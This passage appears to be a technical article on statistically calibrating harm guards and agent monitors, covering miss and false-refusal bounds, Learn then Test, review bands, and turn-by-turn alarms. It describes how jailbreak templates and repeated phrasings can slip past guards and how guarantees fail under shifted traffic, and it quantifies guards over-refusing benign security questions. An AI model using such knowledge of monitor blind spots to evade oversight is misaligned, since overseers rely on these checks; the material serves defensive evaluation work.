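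| Bound | Misses of severity 1 | Misses of severity 0.1 | Examples needed if the guard misses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 4 | Not applicable | 149 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 3 | 33 | 149 |
| Betting, fixed bet of 0.7 | 3 | 55 | 216 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 6 | 432 |
| Simple Hoeffding | None certifiable | None certifiable | 3,745 |

For comparison, the average guarantee would allow nine misses of severity 1 or 90 of severity 0.1.

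Bates and colleagues found a similar ordering when they simulated a million samples for each of many loss distributions. The betting bound was the tightest for all the graded losses they tried and about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for losses of 0 or 1. They recommend the exact binomial bound for losses of 0 or 1. A bound common in statistical software, based on the normal distribution, failed too often when the true rate was small and the sample was not large.

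As a rule of thumb, they also suggest using enough examples to bring the bound within 10% of the true rate. They estimate that this takes about 1,000 examples for a 10% limit, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%. These numbers are too low for losses of 0 or 1, which vary more than graded ones. For example, with a true missed-harm rate of 1% and a δ of 10%, this would take about 16,000 harmful conversations.

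### Why exchangeability is no longer enough

The average guarantee concerns one new conversation and requires only exchangeability, whereas a high-confidence guarantee concerns the error rate across the whole population of harmful conversations. To estimate that rate from a count of misses, the company needs conversations drawn independently from the population, so that each provides separate evidence. Gao states that exchangeability alone does not support this kind of bound.

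Suppose attackers use a large pool of jailbreak templates, and the guard gives low scores to conversations from 20% of them. The company picks one template at random, and all 500 calibration conversations and the next new one come from it. These 501 conversations are exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds for the new one. But there is an 80% chance that the company picked a template the guard detects easily, and the threshold would then be too high to catch conversations from the low-scoring 20%. The true missed-harm rate across the pool would be about 20%, and the chance of this failure would be 80% instead of 5%.

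The binomial calculation is wrong because it counts the 500 conversations as 500 independent pieces of evidence about the pool, when they amount to one. It should instead count independent units, such as templates or attackers, as with the red-team data discussed earlier. With a δ of 5%, a 5% limit on missed harm would need at least 59 independent templates, compared with 19 for a guarantee that holds only on average.

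Extra confidence also does not protect against a change in the traffic. In one of Gao's settings, a threshold calibrated on 100 safe cases should have kept false alarms below 10%, but the monitor flagged 18.7% of the safe test cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a false alarm rate that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

### Learn then test

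Risk-controlling prediction sets need a single setting that the company can adjust from strict to lenient, and an error that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, needs neither. It starts by assuming that every setting is unsafe and certifies a setting only if the data contradict that assumption.

1. The company lists the settings it might use, such as 100 values of λ, before looking at the calibration results.
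2. For each setting, it states the null hypothesis that the true error rate is above α.
3. It computes a p-value for each hypothesis, meaning the chance of seeing an error count this low if the true rate were α. For missed harm, the p-value is the binomial sum given earlier, so a threshold with four misses in 500 has a p-value of 2.8%. Graded losses can use Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values.
4. It applies a multiple-testing procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of certifying even one unsafe setting, at or below δ.
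5. It picks any certified setting it likes.

The simplest procedure for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 thresholds and a δ of 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.05%. One miss in 500 gives a p-value of 0.046% and passes, but two misses give 0.26% and fail. The correction therefore reduces the allowed misses from four to one.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this loss. The company chooses an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, and tests each setting at the full δ. It stops at the first failure and certifies every setting that passed. It can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. This guarantee holds for any order that does not depend on the calibration data, even if the error rises and falls from one setting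 to the next. For missed harm, testing the sample's scores from lowest to highest allows four misses, the same as the exact binomial rule.

The company can choose any certified setting in step 5 because the guarantee covers all of them together. It can compare their false refusals on the same calibration data and keep the setting with the fewest, without a further correction.

Fixed sequences also give the company a way to calibrate several guards on the same examples and keep the best, despite the earlier warning against doing so. With five guards, it could run a separate fixed sequence for each at a δ of 1%. The chance of certifying an unsafe threshold for any of the five would still be at most 5%. Three misses in 500 have a p-value of 0.98%, so each guard could miss up to three conversations in the sample, one fewer than if the company tested only one guard.

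If no setting passes, the method returns nothing. The company must then collect more data, accept a higher limit or flag everything.

### Two guards with two thresholds

Suppose the company uses both an input guard and an output guard. The system flags a conversation if either guard's score reaches its threshold. The company wants to miss at most 2% of harmful conversations and considers three thresholds for each guard. For each pair of thresholds, the table shows how many of the 500 harmful conversations the system misses and how many of the 2,000 benign ones it refuses.

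| Input threshold | Output threshold 0.5 | Output threshold 0.7 | Output threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 missed, 180 refused | 1 missed, 150 refused | 3 missed, 130 refused |
| 0.7 | 1 missed, 110 refused | 2 missed, 70 refused | 7 missed, 48 refused |
| 0.9 | 2 missed, 84 refused | 6 missed, 40 refused | 15 missed, 14 refused |

Pairs of input and output thresholds have no natural order from strict to lenient. Raising the input threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 while lowering the output threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 relaxes the input guard but tightens the output guard, so the upper-confidence-bound rule has no single order in which to check the pairs.

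Learn then Test can treat the nine pairs of thresholds as separate settings. With a δ of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.56% for each pair. Two misses give a p-value of 0.26% and three give 0.98%, so the procedure certifies only the five pairs with at most two misses. Of these, the pair with both thresholds at 0.7 refuses the fewest benign conversations, 70 of 2,000 or 3.5%. The company can use this pair and state with 95% confidence that it misses at most 2% of harmful conversations. The 3.5% is only an estimate and has no such guarantee.

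With an input threshold of 0.9 and an output threshold of 0.7, the system refuses only 40 benign conversations and has six misses, or 1.2% of the sample. But if the true miss rate were 2%, six or fewer misses would still occur 12.8% of the time, so this pair would fail even if it were the only one the company tested.

A finer grid makes the Bonferroni correction impractical. Even a pair with no misses in 500 harmful conversations has a p-value of 0.0041%, so the correction could not certify any pair in a grid of more than 1,218. Testing the pairs in a fixed order avoids this, but the company has to choose a good order without using the calibration results. It could use 200 of the harmful conversations to choose the order and the other 300 to test the pairs, but a 2% limit would then allow only one miss in the 300.

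Angelopoulos and colleagues also use graphical procedures, which start by dividing δ among some of the settings. When a setting passes, its share goes to neighbouring settings, making them easier to certify. They tested this on an image classifier with one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for controlling how many labels it returned. The grid had about a million threshold pairs, and they used 8,000 calibration images and a δ of 10%. The procedure broke a limit in 10% of the random data splits, almost exactly matching the permitted failure probability.

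The alternative to testing is a bound that holds for every setting at once. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived one with carefully optimized constants, but in their example of limiting false labels on images, the bound was very conservative until the calibration set reached roughly 100,000 images. Testing works better because it only requires deciding whether certain settings are safe, whereas a simultaneous bound requires estimating the error rate at all of them.

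### Errors that rise and fall

Learn then Test can also limit the share of released conversations that are harmful, which, as noted earlier, can rise or fall with the threshold. Suppose that 2% of traffic to some product is harmful, and the operator wants at most 0.5% of released conversations to be harmful, with a δ of 5%. People label 2,000 random conversations, and the operator tests three thresholds in increasing order:

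| Threshold | Released | Harmful among released | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,800 | 3 | 2.1% |
| 0.4 | 1,900 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 1,950 | 4 | 3.4% |

Each p-value comes from the same binomial sum, with the number of released conversations as n. All three thresholds pass. The p-value decreases when the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5 because the higher threshold releases 50 more benign conversations and no more harmful ones, so a smaller share of the released conversations is harmful.

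A fixed sequence for this error should begin at a threshold that releases at least 598 conversations, because fewer cannot support a 0.5% limit even if none are harmful. A threshold that released fewer would always fail and end the sequence before it reached a useful setting. The operator can find a suitable starting point from the scores, without looking at the labels.

### A comparison on real model outputs

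*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared three of these bounds on outputs from six open-weight language models. The tasks were finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data in a structured format. The system released an answer only if its confidence score was high enough, and the limit applied to the average error among released answers. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease this error, so Kotte used fixed-sequence testing.

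The study covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit, with limits from 5% to 20% and a δ of 10%. The table shows how many combinations each bound could certify.

| | Simple Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 716 combinations | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| 88 with low-variance losses | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| 628 with high-variance losses | 4 | 7 | 8 |

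In the main experiment, none of the certified combinations exceeded its limit on the test data. The betting bound's advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With 10% of each dataset used for calibration, that bound certified 4.2% of combinations, compared with 1.9% for empirical Bernstein and 1.1% for Hoeffding. Kotte computed the bettor's final wealth under 22 orders of the examples, fixed in advance, and used the lowest so that the result would not depend on a lucky order.

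Most combinations failed under every bound, largely because the models were wrong far more often than the limit allowed. When models are wrong that often, no bound can help unless the system withholds many answers.

The ranking changed at looser limits. With a 30% limit, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. Kotte attributes the change to the fixed last term in the Bernstein bound, which, when losses vary a lot, outweighs the benefit of measuring the variance.

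The comparison somewhat favours the newer bounds because its baseline is the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality. Kotte notes that Hoeffding–Bentkus always does at least as well as that baseline, but tested it only as a side check. Thresholds certified with Hoeffding–Bentkus exceeded their limits on test data in 6 of 479 cases, within the permitted 10%. The study did not include content moderation or test the exact binomial bound, which is the natural choice when a harmful conversation is either caught or missed. Its results are more relevant to an operator who grades harm by severity and has few examples. For that operator, a betting bound is probably worth the extra computation.

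## Bounding missed harm and false refusals at once

Each guarantee so far limits one kind of error and leaves the other uncontrolled. A company that certifies a 2% limit on missed harm still has to measure how many benign conversations its threshold refuses. If it also sets a limit on false refusals, there may be no threshold that meets both limits.

### What calibration cannot improve

Each threshold gives the guard one missed-harm rate and one false-refusal rate, and calibration only chooses among these pairs. The guard can meet any limit on missed harm alone by blocking everything, or on false refusals alone by blocking nothing. To lower one rate without raising the other, the company needs a guard that better separates harmful from benign conversations.

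To see how much separation this takes, suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by d. (These are raw scores, so they can fall below 0 or above 1.) To miss 2% of harmful conversations, the company sets λ 2.05 standard deviations below the harmful mean. If d is 3, λ is 0.95, and about 17% of benign conversations score at least that high.

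| Separation (d) | False refusals with 5% missed harm | With 2% missed harm | With 1% missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 52% | 63% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Both errors can be at most 2% only if λ is at least 2.05 above the benign mean and at least 2.05 below the harmful mean, so d must be about 4.1. In general, a threshold that meets both limits exists only if

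$$z_{\alpha_1} + z_{\alpha_2} \le d$$

where α₁ and α₂ are the two limits and z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With d at 3, the best the guard can do on both errors at once is 6.7% each. Yet this guard would look excellent on a benchmark, because it scores a random harmful conversation above a random benign one 98.3% of the time.

With 500 harmful conversations for calibration and a 2% limit, the high-confidence rule misses 1.0% of harmful conversations on average, so in this model it would refuse about a quarter of benign ones. A larger calibration set would lower that share towards 17%, but never below it.

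The same trade-off appears in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, which selects a system prompt instead of a threshold. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents, the guard found by its adaptive search refused 42% of benign inputs under a 10% limit on missed attacks, and 14% under a 30% limit. With a newer model as the guard, the false refusal rate under the 10% limit was 22%.

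The false-refusal rate also depends on which benign conversations the company counts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model prompted to act as a classifier, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. A company could therefore meet a 2% limit on its overall false-refusal rate while wrongly refusing security professionals far more often.

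### Certifying both limits

Learn then Test certifies a setting when the data contradict the assumption that it is unsafe. The method extends easily to two limits, with a setting counted as unsafe if it breaks either one. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute a p-value for each limit and use the larger, so a setting has to pass both tests. A setting that breaks a limit can pass only if the test for that limit gives the wrong result, so the second limit requires no further correction.

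In the earlier example with an input guard and an output guard, the company tested nine pairs of thresholds and chose one that refused 3.5% of benign conversations, but it had no guarantee on that figure. Now it adds a 5% limit on false refusals to its 2% limit on missed harm. With nine pairs and a δ of 5%, both p-values must be at most 0.56%. These are the results for five of the pairs:

| Input and output thresholds | Missed, of 500 | Refused, of 2,000 | p-value for missed harm | p-value for false refusals |
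|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1 | 110 | 0.05% | 86% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 2 | 70 | 0.26% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 2 | 84 | 0.26% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 6 | 40 | 12.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 15 | 14 | 95% | under 0.01% |

Only the pair with both thresholds at 0.7 passes. The company can state with 95% confidence that this pair misses at most 2% of harmful conversations and refuses at most 5% of benign ones.

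A company with one guard and one threshold can search from both ends of the scale. It uses the harmful scores to find the highest λ that passes the missed-harm test, and the benign scores to find the lowest λ that passes the false-refusal test. If the lowest is no higher than the highest, any threshold from one to the other meets both limits. Either search can return a threshold that exceeds its limit, so the company has to divide δ between them. With 2% limits on both errors and a δ of 5%, it might assign 3% to missed harm and 2% to false refusals. A threshold would then pass both tests if the guard missed at most 4 of the 500 harmful conversations and refused at most 27 of the 2,000 benign ones.

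### When no threshold passes

If the company lowers its limit on false refusals from 5% to 4%, no pair passes both tests. The certified set is then empty, but this does not prove that the guard breaks the limits. With both thresholds at 0.7, the guard missed 0.4% of harmful conversations and refused 3.5% of benign ones in the sample, so it may well satisfy both limits, but the sample is too small to confirm it. If the rates stayed the same, about 10,000 benign conversations would be enough to certify this pair, or about 1,900 harmful conversations would be enough to certify the pair at 0.9 and 0.7.

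With a 1% limit on false refusals, however, none of the nine pairs meets both limits, even in the sample. The pair at 0.9 and 0.9 refuses only 0.7% of benign conversations but misses 3% of harmful ones, and every other pair refuses at least 2% of benign conversations. The guard itself is probably too weak, although the sample is not conclusive. If the pair at 0.9 and 0.9 had a true miss rate of 2%, a sample of 500 harmful conversations would still include 15 or more misses about 8% of the time.

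Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, call these two situations sample-limited and model-limited. They studied software that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, and they limited the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. For limits they could not certify, they used the observed scores to project how many labelled alarms they would need. They had 1,555 alarms, and testing 885 settings at once would take about 800 for a 10% limit and 4,000 for a 5% limit. They caution that these projections assume the distribution of scores stays the same.

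Testing too many settings can prevent certification. Syed and Yasaei ran a stricter version of the test that used separate data for selecting and certifying a setting. At the 5% limit, their grid of 885 settings produced a certificate in only 1 of 15 runs. When they also used the selection data to choose a coarser grid, they obtained a certificate in 8 runs, because testing fewer settings required a smaller correction for each. They devised this rule after seeing the large grid perform badly, so the improvement needs confirmation on other data.

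The opposite problem is a list that contains no good candidates. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, a fixed pool of 20 prompts produced no certified prompt in 4 of 12 test settings. A search that used certification results to guide the writing of new prompts found one in all 12. The search received only restricted summaries of the calibration results, to keep the guarantee valid. The certificates cover only missed attacks, and the paper leaves joint control of false refusals to future work.

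A system that only has to limit missed harm can meet that limit by accepting nothing. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) describes a system that does this when no threshold passes, and calls it "trivially safe". A chatbot operator that also has to limit false refusals can't do this, since refusing every conversation breaks the second limit. If no threshold meets both limits, the operator has to collect more data, improve the guard, relax a limit or leave some conversations undecided.

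### Sending uncertain cases for review

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, treat undecided cases as the price of controlling both errors. The company can leave cases undecided by using two thresholds:

- Set λ₁ from the harmful scores, so that at most 2% of harmful conversations fall below it.
- Set λ₂ from the benign scores, so that at most 2% of benign conversations reach or exceed it.
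- If λ₁ is below λ₂, release anything below λ₁, block anything at or above λ₂ and send the rest to a reviewer.
- If λ₂ is at or below λ₁, use any single threshold from λ₂ to λ₁. No review is needed.

For a guarantee that holds on average, λ₁ is the tenth lowest score among the company's harmful conversations, and λ₂ is just above the 40th highest score among its benign ones. The rule always produces a usable decision, because a weak guard just sends more conversations to review.

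Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, prove that thresholds of this kind minimize the overlap between the two classes if the score ranks items by their true probability of belonging to each class. They also interpret λ₂ < λ₁ as a sign that the classes are well separated for the chosen limits. The company could then set stricter limits.

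In the normal model with d at 3, λ₁ is 0.95 and λ₂ is 2.05, and about 15% of each class falls between them. For a million conversations, 0.5% of them harmful, the system would handle them as follows:

| | Released automatically | Sent for review | Blocked automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 harmful | 100 | 760 | 4,140 |
| 995,000 benign | 823,900 | 151,200 | 19,900 |

Reviewers would read about 152,000 conversations to find 760 harmful ones. That is too many for most human teams, so an operator might use a stronger, more expensive model instead.

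### What the guarantee covers and what reviewers add

The two limits apply only to automatic decisions. At most 2% of all harmful conversations are released without review, and at most 2% of all benign ones are blocked without review. Reviewers make further errors. If a share q of harmful conversations goes to review and reviewers release a share r of those, then

$$\text{missed-harm rate} \le \alpha + qr$$

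With q at 15% and r at 10%, the overall missed-harm rate could reach 3.5%. The same formula applies to false refusals, with q and r measured on benign conversations. The formula assumes the system withholds its answer until the review is finished. If users get an answer while they wait, every harmful conversation in the band counts as a miss.

The company should measure r on conversations from the band, because those that are hard for the guard may also be hard for reviewers. It also needs labels more reliable than the reviewers' own. If the same reviewers labelled the calibration set, their mistakes would not show up as errors. To keep the overall missed-harm rate at 2%, the company could limit automatic misses to 1%. In the normal model, about 16% of harmful conversations would then go to review, and reviewers could miss at most 6% of them.

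Kramár and colleagues tested a band of this kind with a small classifier that reads Gemini's internal activations. The classifier decided the clear cases, and a larger Gemini model decided the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the small classifier or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. Beyond the best point, sending more cases raised the error, because Flash made mistakes on cases the small classifier would have decided correctly. They chose the thresholds to minimize weighted error on validation data, so the method doesn't guarantee a limit on either error rate.

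MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for an open-source Python library, does provide guarantees, but on different quantities. A judge model scores whether an answer is hallucinated, meaning that a reference text does not support it. The example uses simulated scores and sets three requirements with 90% confidence:

- At least 85% of the answers the system accepts are correct.
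- At least 80% of the answers it flags are hallucinated.
- It leaves at most 20% of answers undecided.

Three pairs of thresholds passed, and the procedure chose 0.40 and 0.50, the pair that left the fewest answers undecided. On test data, 92.3% of accepted answers were correct, 88.0% of flagged answers were hallucinated and 7.7% were undecided. Tuning without a guarantee chose 0.40 for both thresholds and left nothing undecided. It also met the targets, but only 81.6% of its flagged answers were hallucinated, close to the 80% minimum.

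MAPIE's *How to control LLM risks?* suggests using such methods to censor undesired content. An operator who did so would need to bound different quantities than the example does, because half of the example's answers are hallucinated, while harmful conversations are usually rare. The simulated score distributions imply that the chosen thresholds accept 6.4% of hallucinated answers and flag 12.5% of correct ones. If only 5% of answers were hallucinated, these error rates would stay the same, but the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated would fall from 88% to 27%.

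Syed and Yasaei's results show a similar gap. When at most 10% of silenced alarms were allowed to be genuine, the software silenced 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms (16%), counted over repeated runs. With a 5% limit, it silenced 105 (2.4%).

Some systems can do more than release, review or block an answer. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives average guarantees for a chain of filters, each with its own score and response. For instance, the system might refuse if the harm score is too high and otherwise add a warning if an uncertainty score is too high. Each guarantee limits the average loss from one response, and the method minimizes the loss from releasing answers unchanged. If that loss measures harm, the method keeps harm low but does not guarantee a limit on it. The limits must also be achievable within the range of thresholds the operator allows.

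### The least a system must withhold

An operator may instead want to limit the share of released conversations that are harmful. Kotte gives a minimum for how much any system must then withhold, whether by blocking or by sending to review. Let μ be the share of conversations that are harmful before filtering, α the limit among released ones and w the share withheld. Harmful conversations among those released make up at most α(1 − w) of all traffic. Those withheld make up at most w, which would mean that every withheld conversation was harmful. Therefore

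$$\mu \le \alpha(1-w) + w$$

and rearranging gives

$$w \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If 5% of conversations are harmful and at most 1% of released conversations may be harmful, the system must withhold at least 0.04/0.99, or 4.0%, of all conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, a perfect guard could withhold 4,041 harmful ones and release the other 95,959, which would include 959 harmful ones, or 19% of all the harmful conversations.

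Real guards must withhold more than the minimum because they also withhold some benign conversations. The guard in the normal model, with d = 3, would have to withhold about 5.7%, and a guard whose scores carried no information would have to withhold everything. Kotte attributes part of this excess to how well the score ranks items, so a better guard can reduce it, but no guard, statistical bound or calibration set can bring the total below the minimum.

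For harm that comes in degrees, μ is the average severity, and Kotte replaces the 1 in the denominator with the highest possible severity. If no conversation could rate above 0.5, the average severity were 5% and the limit were 1%, the system would have to withhold at least 8.2% of conversations. A lower maximum severity raises this share because each withheld conversation removes less harm.

The company can estimate this minimum from a random sample of labelled traffic before calibrating. In Kotte's tests on finding names in text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24%, so a 10% limit meant withholding at least 15.6% of its outputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an average error of 42%, the minimum was 35.6%. If the company can't accept withholding that much, it needs a better model or a looser limit.

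## Extending the guarantee to whole conversations and agent tasks

The thresholds so far assume one harm score per conversation. A guard usually scores a conversation at every turn, and a monitor for an agent scores every action, so each has many chances to raise an alarm. A limit that holds at each step does not hold for the whole conversation. The company can calibrate on whole conversations to get a limit that holds for them, but it then has to decide which turns count.

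### How errors add up over steps

Suppose a guard falsely flags a share p of benign turns. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a benign conversation of n turns is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao applies this formula to a 5% false-alarm rate per step:

| Steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Errors within a conversation are rarely independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses may trigger the guard at every turn, while most users never trigger it. If the error rate per turn is p, and we assume nothing about dependence, the share of n-turn conversations with at least one error lies between p and np. A 5% rate per turn could therefore mean that the guard wrongly interrupts anywhere from 5% to 50% of ten-turn conversations, and labelling more individual turns would not narrow that range.

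If a guard missed 20% of harmful turns, each independently, it would miss every harmful turn in a conversation with three of them only 0.8% of the time. But a phrasing that gets past the guard once will probably get past it again, and the first harmful answer may do the damage before the guard catches a later one.

A simple remedy for false alarms is to divide the limit by the number of steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) examines this approach for software that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. With three steps and a 10% overall limit, each step gets a limit of 3.3%. The overall limit then holds however the steps depend on one another, but the per-step limits are stricter than necessary when the same inputs cause errors at several steps.

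### Calibrating on the highest score

A better remedy uses the fact that a guard with one threshold flags a conversation exactly when its highest score reaches that threshold. For a conversation of T turns with harm scores S₁, …, S_T, the company computes

$$M = \max(S_1, \ldots, S_T)$$

and treats M as the conversation's only score. All the earlier counting rules then apply to M. With 2,000 benign conversations and a 1% limit on false refusals, the guard may again interrupt at most 19 conversations in the sample, or 12 for a high-confidence guarantee.

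Dividing the limit would be stricter. If every conversation had ten turns, each turn would get a 0.1% limit, which allows one false alarm at each turn across the 2,000 conversations. The guard could interrupt at most ten conversations in the sample, or only one if all ten false alarms fell in the same conversation.

Using each conversation's maximum score requires no assumption about how its turns depend on each other, but future conversations must resemble the calibration set in length, because longer ones have more chances to reach a high score. If errors are independent and occur on 0.2% of turns, a guard would interrupt 1% of five-turn conversations but 9.5% of fifty-turn ones. Even when the overall limit holds, people who have long conversations will get a disproportionate share of the false refusals.

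The company also needs the scores from every step of the same calibration conversations. It may not have these if its guards come from different vendors and it logs only which checks passed. Li studied this case in two-stage systems. An audit that recorded failures at both stages together gave a bound 13.7% tighter than dividing the limit between the stages, if the audit sample was large enough. Combining separate certificates with a bound on how often both stages fail together tightened the bound by only 0.6% on average.

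### One threshold on a running score

Schirmer and colleagues apply this idea while a model is still generating its output. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the harm score reaches λ, and they calibrate λ on whole outputs or conversations. They use conformal risk control for the guarantee that holds on average and the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound for the one that holds with high confidence.

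They tested the monitor on two collections of harmful content. The Anthropic Red Teaming data consists of conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, each rated for whether the attack succeeded. Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, assessed the conversation so far after every turn. FineHarm contains single prompts and responses, which a small model trained for that task scored token by token.

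False alarms stayed within the limit on both datasets. The monitor caught almost all harmful outputs on FineHarm, but the share it caught on the red-teaming data stayed below 80%. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to Llama Guard not having been trained to detect harm as a conversation unfolds.

The quality of the score also mattered in their mathematics experiments. They replaced a separate checking model with the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words, which required almost no extra computation. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%.

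### Adding up evidence across turns

The highest score ignores everything else in the conversation. An attack that produces several mildly suspicious turns looks the same as a benign conversation with one such turn. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use a sequential test, which accumulates evidence over time. Their goal is to stop agents that are going to fail a task, but the method also applies to harmful conversations. After t turns, the test statistic is

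$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}{p_{\text{benign}}(S_1,\ldots,S_t)}$$

This ratio measures how much more likely the scores so far would be in a harmful conversation than in a benign one. If the ratio is exact, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α in a benign conversation is at most α. For example, suppose a score of 0.4 is three times as common in harmful conversations as in benign ones, and turns are independent within each class. Three such turns give a ratio of 27, which exceeds the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05, although no single turn scored above 0.4.

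The exact ratio is never known in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues use part of the calibration set to train a classifier for each step to estimate the ratio from the scores so far. They use the rest to compute a threshold from the highest estimated ratio in each successful run, with the same binomial rule as the high-confidence method described earlier. The limit on false alarms then holds even if the estimates are poor. Schirmer and colleagues also tried the uncorrected threshold of 1/α with estimated ratios, and the false alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on one model's mathematics solutions.

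The two teams disagree about whether the added complexity is worthwhile. In tests by Sadhuka and colleagues, the sequential test caught more failures than any other method that kept false alarms within the limit. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a 40% limit on false alarms, it caught 78% of failed runs. A calibrated threshold on the raw score caught 36%, with a false-alarm rate of only 12%. The scores were probabilities that a language model wrote as text, so many runs probably had the same score, which may explain part of the gap.

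Schirmer and colleagues found that the sequential test caught more on the red-teaming data and the simple threshold caught more on FineHarm. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier on both. Sadhuka and colleagues, however, report that their test halted failing runs earlier than the alternatives on mathematics problems with a 30% limit, after 5.5 steps on average compared with at least 6.8.

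Part of this disagreement may arise because Schirmer and colleagues average delay only over the outputs a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches 60 attacks at turn 4 of 10, and another catches the same 60 at the same turn plus 20 more at turn 9. The second monitor has a longer average delay, 52.5% of the conversation instead of 40%, even though it never catches an attack later than the first does. The teams also used different models and scores, so the company would have to compare both methods on its own data. The simple threshold is a sensible default because it needs no extra training and leaves the whole calibration set for choosing λ.

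### Limiting missed attacks

The results above limit false alarms. In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues instead limit missed detections by calibrating only on unsafe examples. With a 2% limit, the company would take the highest score from each of its 500 harmful conversations, rank these scores, and set λ at the tenth lowest.

The tests of this version covered only mathematics. Missed errors stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. The false-alarm rate was higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for an older Mistral model that solved 26%.

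Schirmer and colleagues state that sequential tests can control only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses would control missed detections. The swapped test measures evidence that a conversation is safe and limits how often it clears a harmful one. It is less useful for early alarms because a conversation it has not yet cleared is not necessarily suspicious. The company could instead keep the original ratio and set its threshold from the lowest maxima among harmful conversations.

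All these versions count a harmful conversation as caught if an alarm comes at any point. Suppose a conversation's harm scores over four turns are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model gives dangerous instructions at turn 3. With λ at 0.8, the alarm comes at turn 4, after the user has read the instructions, but the conversation still counts as caught in the calibration.

### Stopping before the harm

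Conf-Guard, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds this deadline. Each malicious calibration conversation has a label τ\*, the last turn at which the system can stop without having shown the user an unsafe response. In the example, τ\* is 2. The guard reads each response before the user does, so flagging the response at turn t stops the conversation at turn t − 1. With threshold λ, the stopping turn is

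$$\tau(\lambda) = \min\{t : S_t \ge \lambda\} - 1$$

or the full length of the conversation if no score reaches λ. Calibration picks the highest λ for which

$$\#\{i : \tau_i(\lambda) \le \tau^*_i\} \ge (1-\alpha)(n+1)$$

where # counts the calibration conversations that the system stops in time. With 500 conversations and a 2% limit, it must stop at least 491 in time, so it can be late for nine.

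Their theorem guarantees that the system will stop a new malicious conversation in time with probability at least 1 − α. The conversations have to be exchangeable, but the turns within them do not, and the score must be fixed before calibration. The proof applies conformal risk control directly, because raising λ makes the system stop at the same turn or later, so any conversation's outcome can change only from "in time" to "late".

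The rule again ranks conversations by their maximum score, but each maximum covers only the turns up to and including the first unsafe response. The example conversation's score is therefore 0.7 instead of 0.9. This change can lower the threshold but never raise it, so flagging conversations no later than the first unsafe response may mean more false refusals.

The method works because the guard doesn't intervene until it stops the conversation. Everything before that point is the same as it would have been without a guard, so transcripts collected without one are valid calibration data. If the guard instead warned users and let them continue, their later messages would change, and the company would need to calibrate on transcripts that included the warnings.

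Attacks that fail on their own also count as stopped in time. If half of the company's 500 malicious conversations never produced an unsafe response, all nine permitted misses could be among the other 250. A 2% limit on all attacks would then let through almost 4% of the attacks that would succeed without the guard.

### Better scores for conversations

The theorem holds for any score, so Zhang and colleagues looked for scores that lead to fewer false refusals. The first is the probability of harm estimated by an existing guard. The second, which needs no harmful examples, measures how unusual a response is. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, and the score is the average distance to the five most similar turns in a set of benign conversations.

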